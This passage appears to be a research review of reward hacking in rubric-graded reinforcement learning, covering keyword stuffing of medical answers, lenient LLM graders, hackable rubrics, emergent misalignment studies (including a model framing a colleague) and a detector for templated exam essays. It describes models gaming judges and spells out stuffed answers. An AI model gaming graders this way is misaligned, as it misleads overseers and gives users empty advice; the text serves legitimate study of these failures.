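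In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the kind of junk that had taken hold before. Another kind took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. If keyword stuffing works the same way, banning one stock phrase will probably just lead the model to use another.

These results come from one small model and artificial junk, and nothing took hold within 300 steps in the runs without seeding. That could make keyword stuffing look less likely than it is. Chatbots already tell people to see a professional and often mention risks and warning signs in health answers, so the model needs no seeding to produce these phrases. A phrase that appeared in 20% of answers and earned undeserved credit only 5% of the time would have an exposure of 2.6 in this set-up. In the main runs, nothing with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, though the threshold probably differs for other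 models and graders.

Other examples come from less artificial settings. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during training to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the LLM judge to wrongly pass them. Lyu and colleagues also cite *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which cheating in about 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for the behaviour to return in reinforcement learning. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more directly about rubrics and uses a testbed that deliberately gives the judge known biases.

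### A weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors that graders make without such help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run got its rewards from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but its verdicts did not affect training.

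On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Training can reward the errors in which a grader gives credit that the majority withheld. GPT-4o-mini made such errors on 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, compared with about 5% in both fields for GPT-OSS-120B.

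The researchers compared answers from checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader rejects it at one checkpoint and accepts it at the next. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

The sums run over the criteria of all the test questions. $N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Each is 0 otherwise.

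For example, suppose the model answers the daughter with "Please see a professional" at one checkpoint and with the stuffed answer at the next. The lenient grader newly credits three criteria, worth 5, 4 and 4 points. All three panel models reject the first two criteria, but one model accepts "knowing when to seek urgent care" as meeting the third, advice to seek it today. The exploitation rate is 9/13, or 69%. The 2 points for seeing a professional don't count, because the model already had them. If the model also earned 7 new points on another question, the rate for the two questions together would be 9/20, or 45%.

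With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as the smaller model had.

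The 65% is a share of new credit only, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the model's score was undeserved. It may also exaggerate what the model learned between checkpoints. Because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, some criteria will lose credit and regain it by chance. Once the model stops making real improvements, these criteria make up more of the new credit, and a weak grader is likely to be wrong about many of them.

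That can't be the whole explanation, because the answers stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text gives a quarter, but its table of scores doesn't support that.) With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

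Even the weak grader was useful for about the first 200 steps, and by both measures the model ended up better than it began. Most of the damage came from continuing to train after the score had stopped tracking answer quality. Training with the strong grader avoided that decline, but judges who compared the answers without a rubric still preferred the untrained model, which suggests a problem with the rubrics themselves.

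### How much the panel can settle

The exploitation rate depends on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it. This claim holds only if the three models don't share the same mistakes.

All the graders were compared with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. The panel models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80 in both fields. So when the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. Some of the 15% to 28% may reflect a difference in strictness rather than errors by the training grader.

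The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap is still smaller than one might expect from the exploitation rates. The experts also graded older models' answers to different questions, so the comparison doesn't test the panel on the answers that training produced.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) needs no panel because it uses tasks whose rules a program can check exactly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately damaged graders while an exact grader scored every answer. In every replication run, training with one of the damaged graders produced less true reward than training on the exact score, and the loss was statistically significant in most runs. This supports the general claim that training exploits graders' generous errors, but it can't show how often LLM judges make such errors on medical rubrics.

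Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of any single comparison. The same pattern appeared in two fields and three model sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. But all three models are small by current standards, and these runs don't show whether a more capable model would find subtler ways to please the grader or have less need of them.

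### How much of the unearned credit was keyword stuffing

Across the four main runs, the training grader credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence describing each error, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into six error types, which fall into three families: partial compound (36.0%), implicit taken as explicit (34.6%) and imprecise verification (29.4%).

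The table applies them to the warfarin case, with some criteria rewritten to fit. A grader might wrongly credit any of the answers in it.

| Family | Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer | Keyword stuffing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | A required part is missing | 32.9% | States that the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding and that he should stop the ibuprofen | "Taking both raises his risk of bleeding." | No |
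| Partial compound | The list is too short | 3.1% | Names three signs of internal bleeding | "Dark stools are one sign." | No |
| Implicit taken as explicit | The grader infers the claim | 17.9% | Reads the dark stools as a possible bleed | "A doctor should see him today." | Sometimes |
| Implicit taken as explicit | The reason is missing | 16.6% | Advises him to stop the ibuprofen and explains why | "He should stop the ibuprofen." | No |
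| Imprecise verification | The claim is related but different | 8.3% | States that the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding | "Ibuprofen can upset his stomach." | No |
| Imprecise verification | Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding | "Drug interactions matter." | Yes |

Most of these answers say something true and useful but don't meet the whole criterion. "He should stop the ibuprofen" is good advice even without a reason. A model that learns to give such answers is learning to answer incompletely, which is a different fault from keyword stuffing.

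Topic matching is the error that a stuffed answer depends on. Inferred claims are harder to classify. The grader makes the same mistake when it reads a diagnosis into "A doctor should see him today" as when it reads one into "signs of bleeding", but only the first answer helps the daughter. If some of the inferred claims count as keyword stuffing, then keyword stuffing accounts for between 21% and 39% of the wrongly credited criteria. This range counts grader errors rather than stuffed answers, because a mostly good answer can also get credit on one criterion for merely mentioning the topic.

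The most common error is accepting a criterion when the answer is missing part of it. The grading instructions address this error most directly, since they require an answer to meet every part of a criterion. They make an exception for criteria that contain "such as", "for example" or "including", where the answer need not cover all the examples. A grader that applied this exception too broadly would make this same error, though the paper doesn't test whether that happened.

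GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the six types of unearned credit were nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training. The trained model received more unearned credit of every type as training went on, and there is no sign that it moved from half-finished answers toward pure keyword stuffing.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the similar proportions reflect basic limits of rubric grading rather than the blind spots of one model. That may be right, but their method makes the errors look alike. They instructed GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and to begin every sentence with "The verifier failed because it". Such descriptions would hide many differences between a medical error and a scientific one. Each description also starts from the assumption that the training grader was wrong, and GPT-5.4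 was on the panel that had overruled that grader.

### When to stop training

Using three frontier models to detect when training has stopped helping is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader.

A model does far better when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its instructions included the criteria, about twice what the model scored without them at any point in training with the weak grader. So the model could already do most of what the rubrics required, but only when told what that was. These rubric-aided answers can serve as a target, and the gap measures how close the model is to writing them unaided.

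The calculation starts with ten answers per question, which the model writes with the rubric in view. The researchers then work out how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric and without it, as an average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word). The gap is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

averaged over all the answers. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the second probability to 0.46, the gap shrinks to −0.08. A gap of 0 would mean that the rubric made no difference to how probable the model found these answers.

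In each of the four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing is better evidence than the correlation, because any two measures that improve quickly and then level off will correlate. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and in the weak-grader medical runs for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, both occurred at the same step. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so anyone watching only that score in the weak-grader runs would have seen no reason to stop training.

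The gap does not seem to simply track length. Rubric-aided answers tend to be long and training makes unaided answers longer, so if length explained the gap, it should have closed most where the answers grew most. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, but the gap stopped closing with the weak grader. The researchers also checked that the target, the panel's score for rubric-aided answers, stayed stable. In medicine, it remained between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the run with the weak grader.

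Choosing checkpoints by the gap had a modest practical benefit in these runs. Choosing the checkpoint with the best training score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel score, apparently out of 100, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13. If the gap stops closing, someone still has to read the answers to find out whether the cause is keyword stuffing, half-finished answers or a model that has learned all it can.

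### School of Reward Hacks

A model that has learned to collect undeserved points on one kind of task might also do so on others. Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested this with *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), a set of short language and coding tasks. According to *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), each prompt specifies a measure that can be gamed. Each task has one answer that games the measure and another that is an honest attempt.

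Some of the tasks reward keyword stuffing directly. One asks for a haiku about nature and scores it on its syllables and the number of nature-related words. The answer that games this scoring opens with "Tree tree tree tree tree" and ends with "leaf" five times. It has the correct 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and all 14 of its words are about nature. In a subtler example that Quan and colleagues give from the same category of behaviour, a recommendation letter is scored partly on how often it uses positive words, and it piles up superlatives instead of evidence.

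Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned several models to imitate the gaming answers, and other researchers have since done the same with GPT-4.1. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the models in the original study went on to game new tasks, including some that were more realistic and some that involved more serious cheating. Some of the models also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

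Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning requires the model to find the trick for itself. A 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding tasks and found strong emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models regularly learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst cases, a model misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of trials across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test.

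Yudelson and Ivanov also used reinforcement learning, but unlike the other two teams, they did not tell their models about the available tricks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on coding tasks that could be gamed. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated more often on new tasks, including the non-coding tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*. Neither showed wider misbehaviour, although both did after fine-tuning on written examples of bad conduct. The cheating spread unevenly, and in unfamiliar settings the models often tried only the first trick they came up with. *Countdown-Code* likewise found that cheating carried over to harder coding problems, but at lower rates.

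Keyword stuffing is therefore more likely to spread to similar tasks than to make the model malicious. But even the evidence that it spreads has a gap, because the prompts in *School of Reward Hacks* explain how the answer will be scored, while Mahmoud and colleagues never showed the model the rubric during training. A model that stuffs a haiku with nature words after being told they earn points may behave quite differently when a user asks about her father's medicine and the prompt doesn't mention scoring.

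The gaming answers are also unusually blatant. Quan and colleagues asked language models to spot this kind of gaming, mostly in examples from *School of Reward Hacks* and a similar dataset. The four best models with complete results were right 91% to 95% of the time. Training against a competent LLM judge is unlikely to produce "Tree tree tree tree tree", because the judge would reject it. Such training rewards answers the judge accepts, which should be harder to recognise.

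## Rubric items that a mention alone can satisfy

In the warfarin case, the strict grader could deny the stuffed answer most of the points because the criteria required a claim or specific advice. Suppose a less careful rubric writer had asked the answer to mention drug interactions (5 points), signs of bleeding (4) and when to seek urgent care (4), and to advise seeing a professional (2). The stuffed answer does all of this and also earns the 5 points for not approving the ibuprofen, so the strict grader has to give it 20/20, the same score as the honest answer. A better grader wouldn't help, because the strict grader has made no mistake in applying the rubric.

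In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe keyword stuffing, which they call surface pattern matching, as one consequence of criteria that specify what to evaluate but not how. Their example is a model that writes "I have ensured safety". They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

### How wording changes what an item rewards

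Mahmoud and colleagues sort rubric items into seven classes by what the grader has to check. Five are presence-based: topic mentions, lists of entities such as symptoms, specific assertions, safety disclaimers, and style or formatting. The other two are absence-based: verified correctness, which requires the grader to check that the answer contains no false claims, and constraints, which prohibit particular content.

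A small change in wording can move an item from one class to another. The table shows this for two items from the warfarin rubric, one about the drug interaction and one about seeing a professional. The verdicts are from a strict grader.

| Wording | Class | Does the stuffed answer meet it? | Does an empty answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions drug interactions | Topic mention | Yes | No |
| Names both of the father's drugs | Listed entities | No | No |
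| States that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | Specific assertion | No | No |
| Makes no false claim about how the drugs interact | Verified correctness | Yes | Yes |
| Advises seeing a professional | Disclaimer | Yes | No |
| Advises that a doctor see him today | Specific assertion | No | No |
| Puts the advice about care in its own paragraph | Formatting | No | No |
| Does not advise waiting for the symptoms to pass | Prohibited content | Yes | Yes |

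Some rubric wordings that fail the stuffed answer would pass a slightly better one. An answer can name both drugs by repeating the daughter's question, and it can satisfy the formatting item with a line break. Items that require specific assertions are much harder to satisfy without helping her.

The stuffed answer passes the absence-based items because it makes no claims that could be false or forbidden. Adding more of these items to a rubric would discourage a model from padding its answers with errors, but not with empty phrases.

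### What the rubrics in one study rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 items from the rubrics for 500 prompts in RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Presence-based items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were more evenly split, with 76.1% presence-based and 22.5% absence-based, partly because they include items with negative points.

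According to the researchers, the imbalance arises because a rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might mislead or go off topic.

They then compared the untrained model with the one they had trained on medical questions using the strong grader. The last column of the table shows each class's weight multiplied by its change, which is how many points the class added to the overall score out of 100.

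| Class | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Listed entities | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| Disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
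| Prohibited content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Overall, the share of presence-based items the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The drop comes entirely from prohibited content and is small enough that "flat" may be more accurate.

More than half of the 90.2% consists of specific assertions, which a bare mention can't satisfy if the grading is accurate, so the share of the rubric open to keyword stuffing is well below 90.2%. Topic mentions, lists and disclaimers are more vulnerable to it. Together they carry about 30% of the weight but produced about half of the gain. Disclaimers alone produced over a fifth of the gain with 8% of the weight.

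On the HealthBench prompts, the same trained model improved by 8.6 points on both topic mentions and specific assertions, and by just under 11 points on both lists and disclaimers. These results make it less certain that the model learned the easiest points first. They look more like the effect of responses that cover more material in general. Many of the new disclaimers may also have been good advice.

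The classes are approximate. Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a listed-entity item, taken from HealthBench, requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares many features with other skin conditions, which is really a specific assertion. Such mistakes blur the differences between the presence-based classes but have less effect on the overall split between presence and absence.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

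To test whether higher rubric scores meant better answers, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three models on the reference panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers with and without the rubric. On the medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time without it.

On 432 of the 500 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner in both comparisons. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the opposite happened on only 8. Because the same three models judged both comparisons, the disagreement has to come from their instructions rather than from a difference in the judges' capability.

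The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions without the rubric. The last column shows the change when the same two models answered HealthBench's prompts.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
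| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller changes on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics. But the rubrics can't explain these ratings, because the model never trained on them and the rubric-free judges never saw them. Length is a likelier explanation. The trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

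The training grader also affected quality, even though the rubrics stayed the same. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Training with the weak grader also led to longer answers in both fields.

### Whether the rubric-free judges are right

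Someone who trusts the rubrics could say that the trained model's answers are better and that the rubric-free judges just prefer short ones. Completeness matters in medical advice because a patient can easily skip an unneeded paragraph, while a missing warning never reaches her. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics gave most of their points for things an answer should contain, and the trained model also improved by their standards. Even the rubric-free judges rated its answers more complete.

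"Rubric-free" is also a slightly misleading name. The judges had no rubric for each prompt, but their instructions told them to score conciseness, among other dimensions, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Judges who follow these instructions will tend to mark long answers down.

The scale for factual correctness has a similar effect, because it counts errors. An answer gets 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three errors and gets a 3, even though the error rate is the same.

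Something like this may have happened here. As training went on, answers that met more presence-based items also contained more claims, including more false ones. But the correlation between meeting these items and the share of claims that were false was about −0.01, so there is no sign that individual claims became less reliable.

This accounts for some of the decline, but it doesn't rule out the rubrics as a cause. Three false claims in medical advice are worse than one, even if the advice also contains more true claims, because the daughter could act on any of them. The rubrics also gave the model very little reason to leave anything out. Any preference LLM judges have about length is usually for longer answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* lists a preference for verbosity among their known biases.

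The results support the claim that these rubrics don't penalize faults that capable judges notice when told to look for them. Clinicians have not yet compared the two models, so the results don't establish that patients would be better off with the untrained one.

### Did the presence-based items cause the decline?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the dominance of presence-based items led to the longer and weaker answers, but they say plainly that their evidence is correlational. They measured how length and rubric scores changed for the same prompt at eight points in training. Before calculating the correlations, they subtracted each prompt's average:

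$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

$x_{i,t}$ is a measurement for prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is that prompt's average over all checkpoints. This step matters most for the counts of false claims. Hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, so pooling all prompts would make high scores appear to go with fewer errors, regardless of how training affected them.

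After this adjustment, scores on presence-based items correlated with length at 0.53, while scores on absence-based items had almost no correlation with it. That fits the researchers' suspicion. However, length and presence-based scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

Meeting the disclaimer items correlated with answer length at 0.42, compared with 0.37 for meeting the specific assertions. But a disclaimer takes only a sentence or so, so disclaimers can't account for much of the growth in average answer length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. At least part of the correlation must reflect other things that changed over the same period.

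A proper test would be to train the same model on the same prompts with a different balance of rubric items. Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step.

### RIFT: looking for rubrics that are open to gaming

A few weak items matter less if the rest of the rubric is demanding, so Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) assess rubrics as a whole. Their paper, *RIFT*, lists eight faults that a rubric can have, such as subjective wording, missing criteria and redundant criteria. The researchers, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, collected 85 human-written and automatically generated rubrics from five sources. Three experts annotated each rubric. Over four rounds, they labeled rubrics, noted problems that the list didn't cover, and revised the list.

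One of the eight faults is "hackable". A rubric has this fault if an answer could easily get a top score by inflating features such as its length, the number of items in a list or repeated keywords, without becoming any better. In one example, a rubric for a recommendation gives 5 points for at least ten pros and 5 for at least ten cons, but does not require any of them to be relevant. The definition also covers rubrics that reward bare assertions, such as calling a place "quiet" without evidence. A count is acceptable if strong requirements come with it. For example, a rubric that requires five study tips is not hackable if the tips must differ from one another and each must include a concrete example.

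The experts labeled 13.3% of the automatically generated rubrics as hackable, and none of the human-written ones. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 generated and 19 human-written rubrics, so the experts probably labeled four rubrics as hackable.

That is far below the 90.2% of weight that Mahmoud and colleagues found in presence-based items, but the two figures are compatible, because a presence-based item can be demanding and one easy item isn't enough for a top score. The hackable label probably also misses some rubrics that a mention can satisfy. For example, the mention-only version of the warfarin rubric fits the definition of hackable, but it also fits another RIFT fault, "low signal", because a useless answer and a good one get the same score. The experts applied the "low signal" label to 40.0% of the generated rubrics and 21.1% of the human-written ones.

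### How reliably people and programs find them

Across all eight faults, pairs of experts agreed 87% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Agreement on the hackable label was higher, at 93% with a kappa of 0.74. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that handles more than two annotators, was 0.72.

The sample behind these figures may be very small. All three values for the hackable label are exactly what would result if the experts had labeled ten rubrics in the final round, all of them had called one rubric hackable, and a single expert had called one other rubric hackable. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how well people recognise this fault in general.

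Qi and colleagues also tried to detect the faults automatically by giving GPT-5.2 the full list of definitions with examples and having it label 50 other rubrics. It did well on subjective wording, with an F1 score of 0.86, but scored 0 on hackable rubrics, meaning it correctly identified none of them.

They tried three indirect signals as well:

- how often four models, using the rubric, agreed on the better of two answers
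- how often weaker models agreed with GPT-5.2 on the better answer
- how much the rubric score varied across four answers from the same model.

The first two signals reached an F1 of 0.40 for detecting hackable rubrics, and the third reached 0.27. These scores may be too high, because the researchers chose each signal's cut-off on the same rubrics they used to test it. If only four of the 50 rubrics were hackable, a program could get 0.40 by finding one of them and raising no false alarms.

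Qi and colleagues suggest that faults like this one are hard to detect because the reader has to anticipate what will happen when someone uses the rubric. An unclear word is visible on the page, but to see that a rubric is hackable, the reader has to imagine a bad answer that would score well.

A later version of the paper, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality*, tests detection by planting faults in sound rubrics. To plant the hackable fault, a model rewrote about half of the criteria in each of 60 rubrics to depend on surface features such as keywords, headings or "mentioning a term rather than being correct about it". GPT-5.5 then scored the rubrics for content validity, or how well the criteria capture what the task requires.

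The planted fault lowered content validity by an average of 2.8 times the standard deviation of the falls, which is a very large effect. A randomly chosen altered rubric outscored a randomly chosen original only 13% of the time. The effect was nearly as large, at 2.5, with three judges from other developers.

This is more encouraging than the earlier F1 scores, but the task was easier. A model had deliberately spoiled half of each rubric, whereas real rubrics can contain just a few weak items that look reasonable. Content validity also fell sharply when the planted criteria were too rigid or graded the wrong thing, so a low score suggests that a rubric is bad but doesn't identify the fault. The criteria's relevance to the task is a better sign of hackability, because it fell by about 2.1 standard deviations for hackable criteria but only 0.6 for rigid criteria and 0.7 for misaligned ones.

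### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

If almost any answer can satisfy an item, the item's wording might show this. In a related experiment, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* trained a classifier to predict whether an LLM judge had marked an item as met, using only the item's text and not the question or the answer.

The classifier's training and test data included about 43,000 HealthBench items, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from four models. It predicted the verdicts better than chance, scoring above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, after the researchers adjusted for the unequal numbers of met and unmet items. They found a similar pattern with about 2,500 items from ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research questions outside medicine.

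Although the paper argues that nobody should be able to recover the correct verdict from the rubric alone, even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from it, because some items are easier to meet than others. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, the untrained model met 54% of the style items but only 21% of the specific assertions. A classifier that learned to tell style items from specific assertions could predict verdicts better than chance, even if every verdict was right and every item was sound.

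The researchers acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the result and don't claim to have found a cause. They then tested whether the judge responded to changes in the answer. For each of 500 HealthBench items, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy the item and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdicts differed in the expected way for only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs.

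Difficulty can't explain this second result, because the judge graded both answers in a pair on the same item. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small and old model, and some of Mistral-7B's answers may not have satisfied or violated the item as intended, although the researchers checked them. The test is good evidence that this judge often overlooks what an answer says. It doesn't show that the rubric's wording decides the verdict instead, or that stronger judges do the same.

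The classifier might still help find weak items. If it confidently predicts that an item will be met regardless of the answer, most honest answers may satisfy the item, or a bare mention may be enough to meet it. Grading a deliberately stuffed answer against the item would help distinguish these cases.

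## Detecting templates: prepared text with slots

Another way to catch keyword stuffing is to look for prepared text in the answers, without changing the rubric. The best-documented example comes from language exams. The education company Pearson runs the Pearson Test of English (PTE), whose results can affect who gets a university place, a job or permission to live in a country. Software scores the essays, and some candidates memorise an essay with gaps and fill in the topic during the exam. *Test-takers have a say* (2023), an interview study, describes candidates collecting ready-made sentences, clauses and linking phrases for language tests.

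*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a template from the web that opens "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge". The template has about 225 fixed words and four gaps. A PTE essay must be 200 to 300 words, so a candidate who puts a word or two in each gap has a complete essay on almost any topic.

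In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) point out that a generic essay like this can seem relevant even to an expert who reads it on its own. They also quote a template for describing a picture aloud, which is mostly "I can see" followed by a colour or a number. Some candidates choose the colours before seeing the picture.

### Why a classifier trained on whole essays overfits

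The obvious approach is to train a classifier to distinguish templated essays from honest ones. The classifier can use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "stand one in good stead" is a 5-gram from the template above, and an essay that contains it probably came from that template.

But a classifier that has learned to rely on this phrase will miss essays from templates that don't contain it. This is overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Samant and colleagues expect the problem both in classifiers that count n-grams and in those built by fine-tuning a language model. Each new template would also require labelling more essays and retraining the classifier.

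The AuDITR detector keeps templates in a list separate from its classifier. The classifier's only inputs are six numbers that measure how much of an essay matches the list or the exam question. When Pearson learns of a new template, it can add the text to the list without retraining the classifier.

### Counting the words that are left

AuDITR first splits each template into sub-templates so that it can detect an essay that joins the introduction of one template to the conclusion of another. It then slides a window of n words along the essay and compares each window with windows from the sub-templates and the exam question.

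The match doesn't have to be exact. AuDITR uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. A program can calculate it step by step:

$$D(i,j) = \min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\}$$

Here $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ items of one sequence and the first $j$ items of the other, and $c$ is 0 if the $i$-th and $j$-th items match and 1 otherwise. When one sequence is empty, the distance is the length of the other. The items can be letters or whole words. If they are words, "seek urgent medical care" is one substitution away from "seek immediate medical care".

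The warfarin case can show how the counting works. Suppose the daughter writes: "My father takes warfarin. He has started ibuprofen for his back pain and now has dark stools. What should we do?" The list contains three sub-templates: "It is understandable to be worried", "It is also important to consider" and "and to consult a healthcare professional". The model replies:

> It is understandable to be worried. Your father takes warfarin and now has dark stools. It is also vital to consider drug interactions and to consult a healthcare professional. He should stop the ibuprofen.

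Samant and colleagues don't give their window length or edit limit. This example uses four-word windows within a single sentence and allows one edit, so "It is also vital" matches "It is also important", and "Your father takes warfarin" matches the daughter's "My father takes warfarin". Of the 34 words, 18 match a sub-template and 9 match the prompt.

| Words that remain after removing | Number | Share of the answer |
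|---|---|---|
| Template text | 16 | 47% |
| Text copied from the prompt | 25 | 74% |
| Both | 7 | 21% |

The last seven words are "drug interactions", which fills the gap in a template, and "He should stop the ibuprofen", the only specific advice in the reply. AuDITR's six numbers would be the same if the last sentence were "He should double the ibuprofen". AuDITR estimates how much of a text is the writer's own, but whether that part is any good needs a separate check.

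The six numbers go into a random forest, which consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training essays. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether fewer than 30% of the words are the candidate's own, and the forest combines the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1. By default, AuDITR flags an essay only if the score reaches 0.8, because Pearson would rather miss a templated essay than penalise an honest one.

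### AuDITR's results

Human raters labelled 319 essays as having little or no templating, some templating, or significant templating. The researchers trained AuDITR on 213 of the essays to pick out those with significant templating, then tested it on the other 106.

It flagged 32 of the 55 heavily templated test essays and none of the other 51. Its precision, the share of flagged essays that were heavily templated, was therefore 100%, and its recall, the share of heavily templated essays it flagged, was 58.2%. Some of the essays it missed contained less template text than the ones it flagged, and others used templates that weren't on the list.

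A test with 51 negative cases can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 7%. Even a low rate would matter, because heavily templated essays could be much rarer in a real exam than in the test, where they made up about half. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 candidates use a template heavily and AuDITR wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch about 29 templated essays and wrongly flag 19 others, so its precision would be only about 60%. As a precaution, Pearson runs AuDITR on recent exam essays before choosing a threshold, and people check a sample of the flagged essays.

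The human labels are not very reliable either. In a separate exercise, two readers gave each of 4,000 essays a yes-or-no label for templating. They agreed on 77.25%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.446. Both sets of readings found templating in more than 70% of the essays, so chance would have produced about 59% agreement. Samant and colleagues explain that raters usually give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they see it, and recognise it only after seeing it several times. The comparable figures for the 319 essays no longer exist, because Pearson's data retention policies led to the loss of the original dataset.

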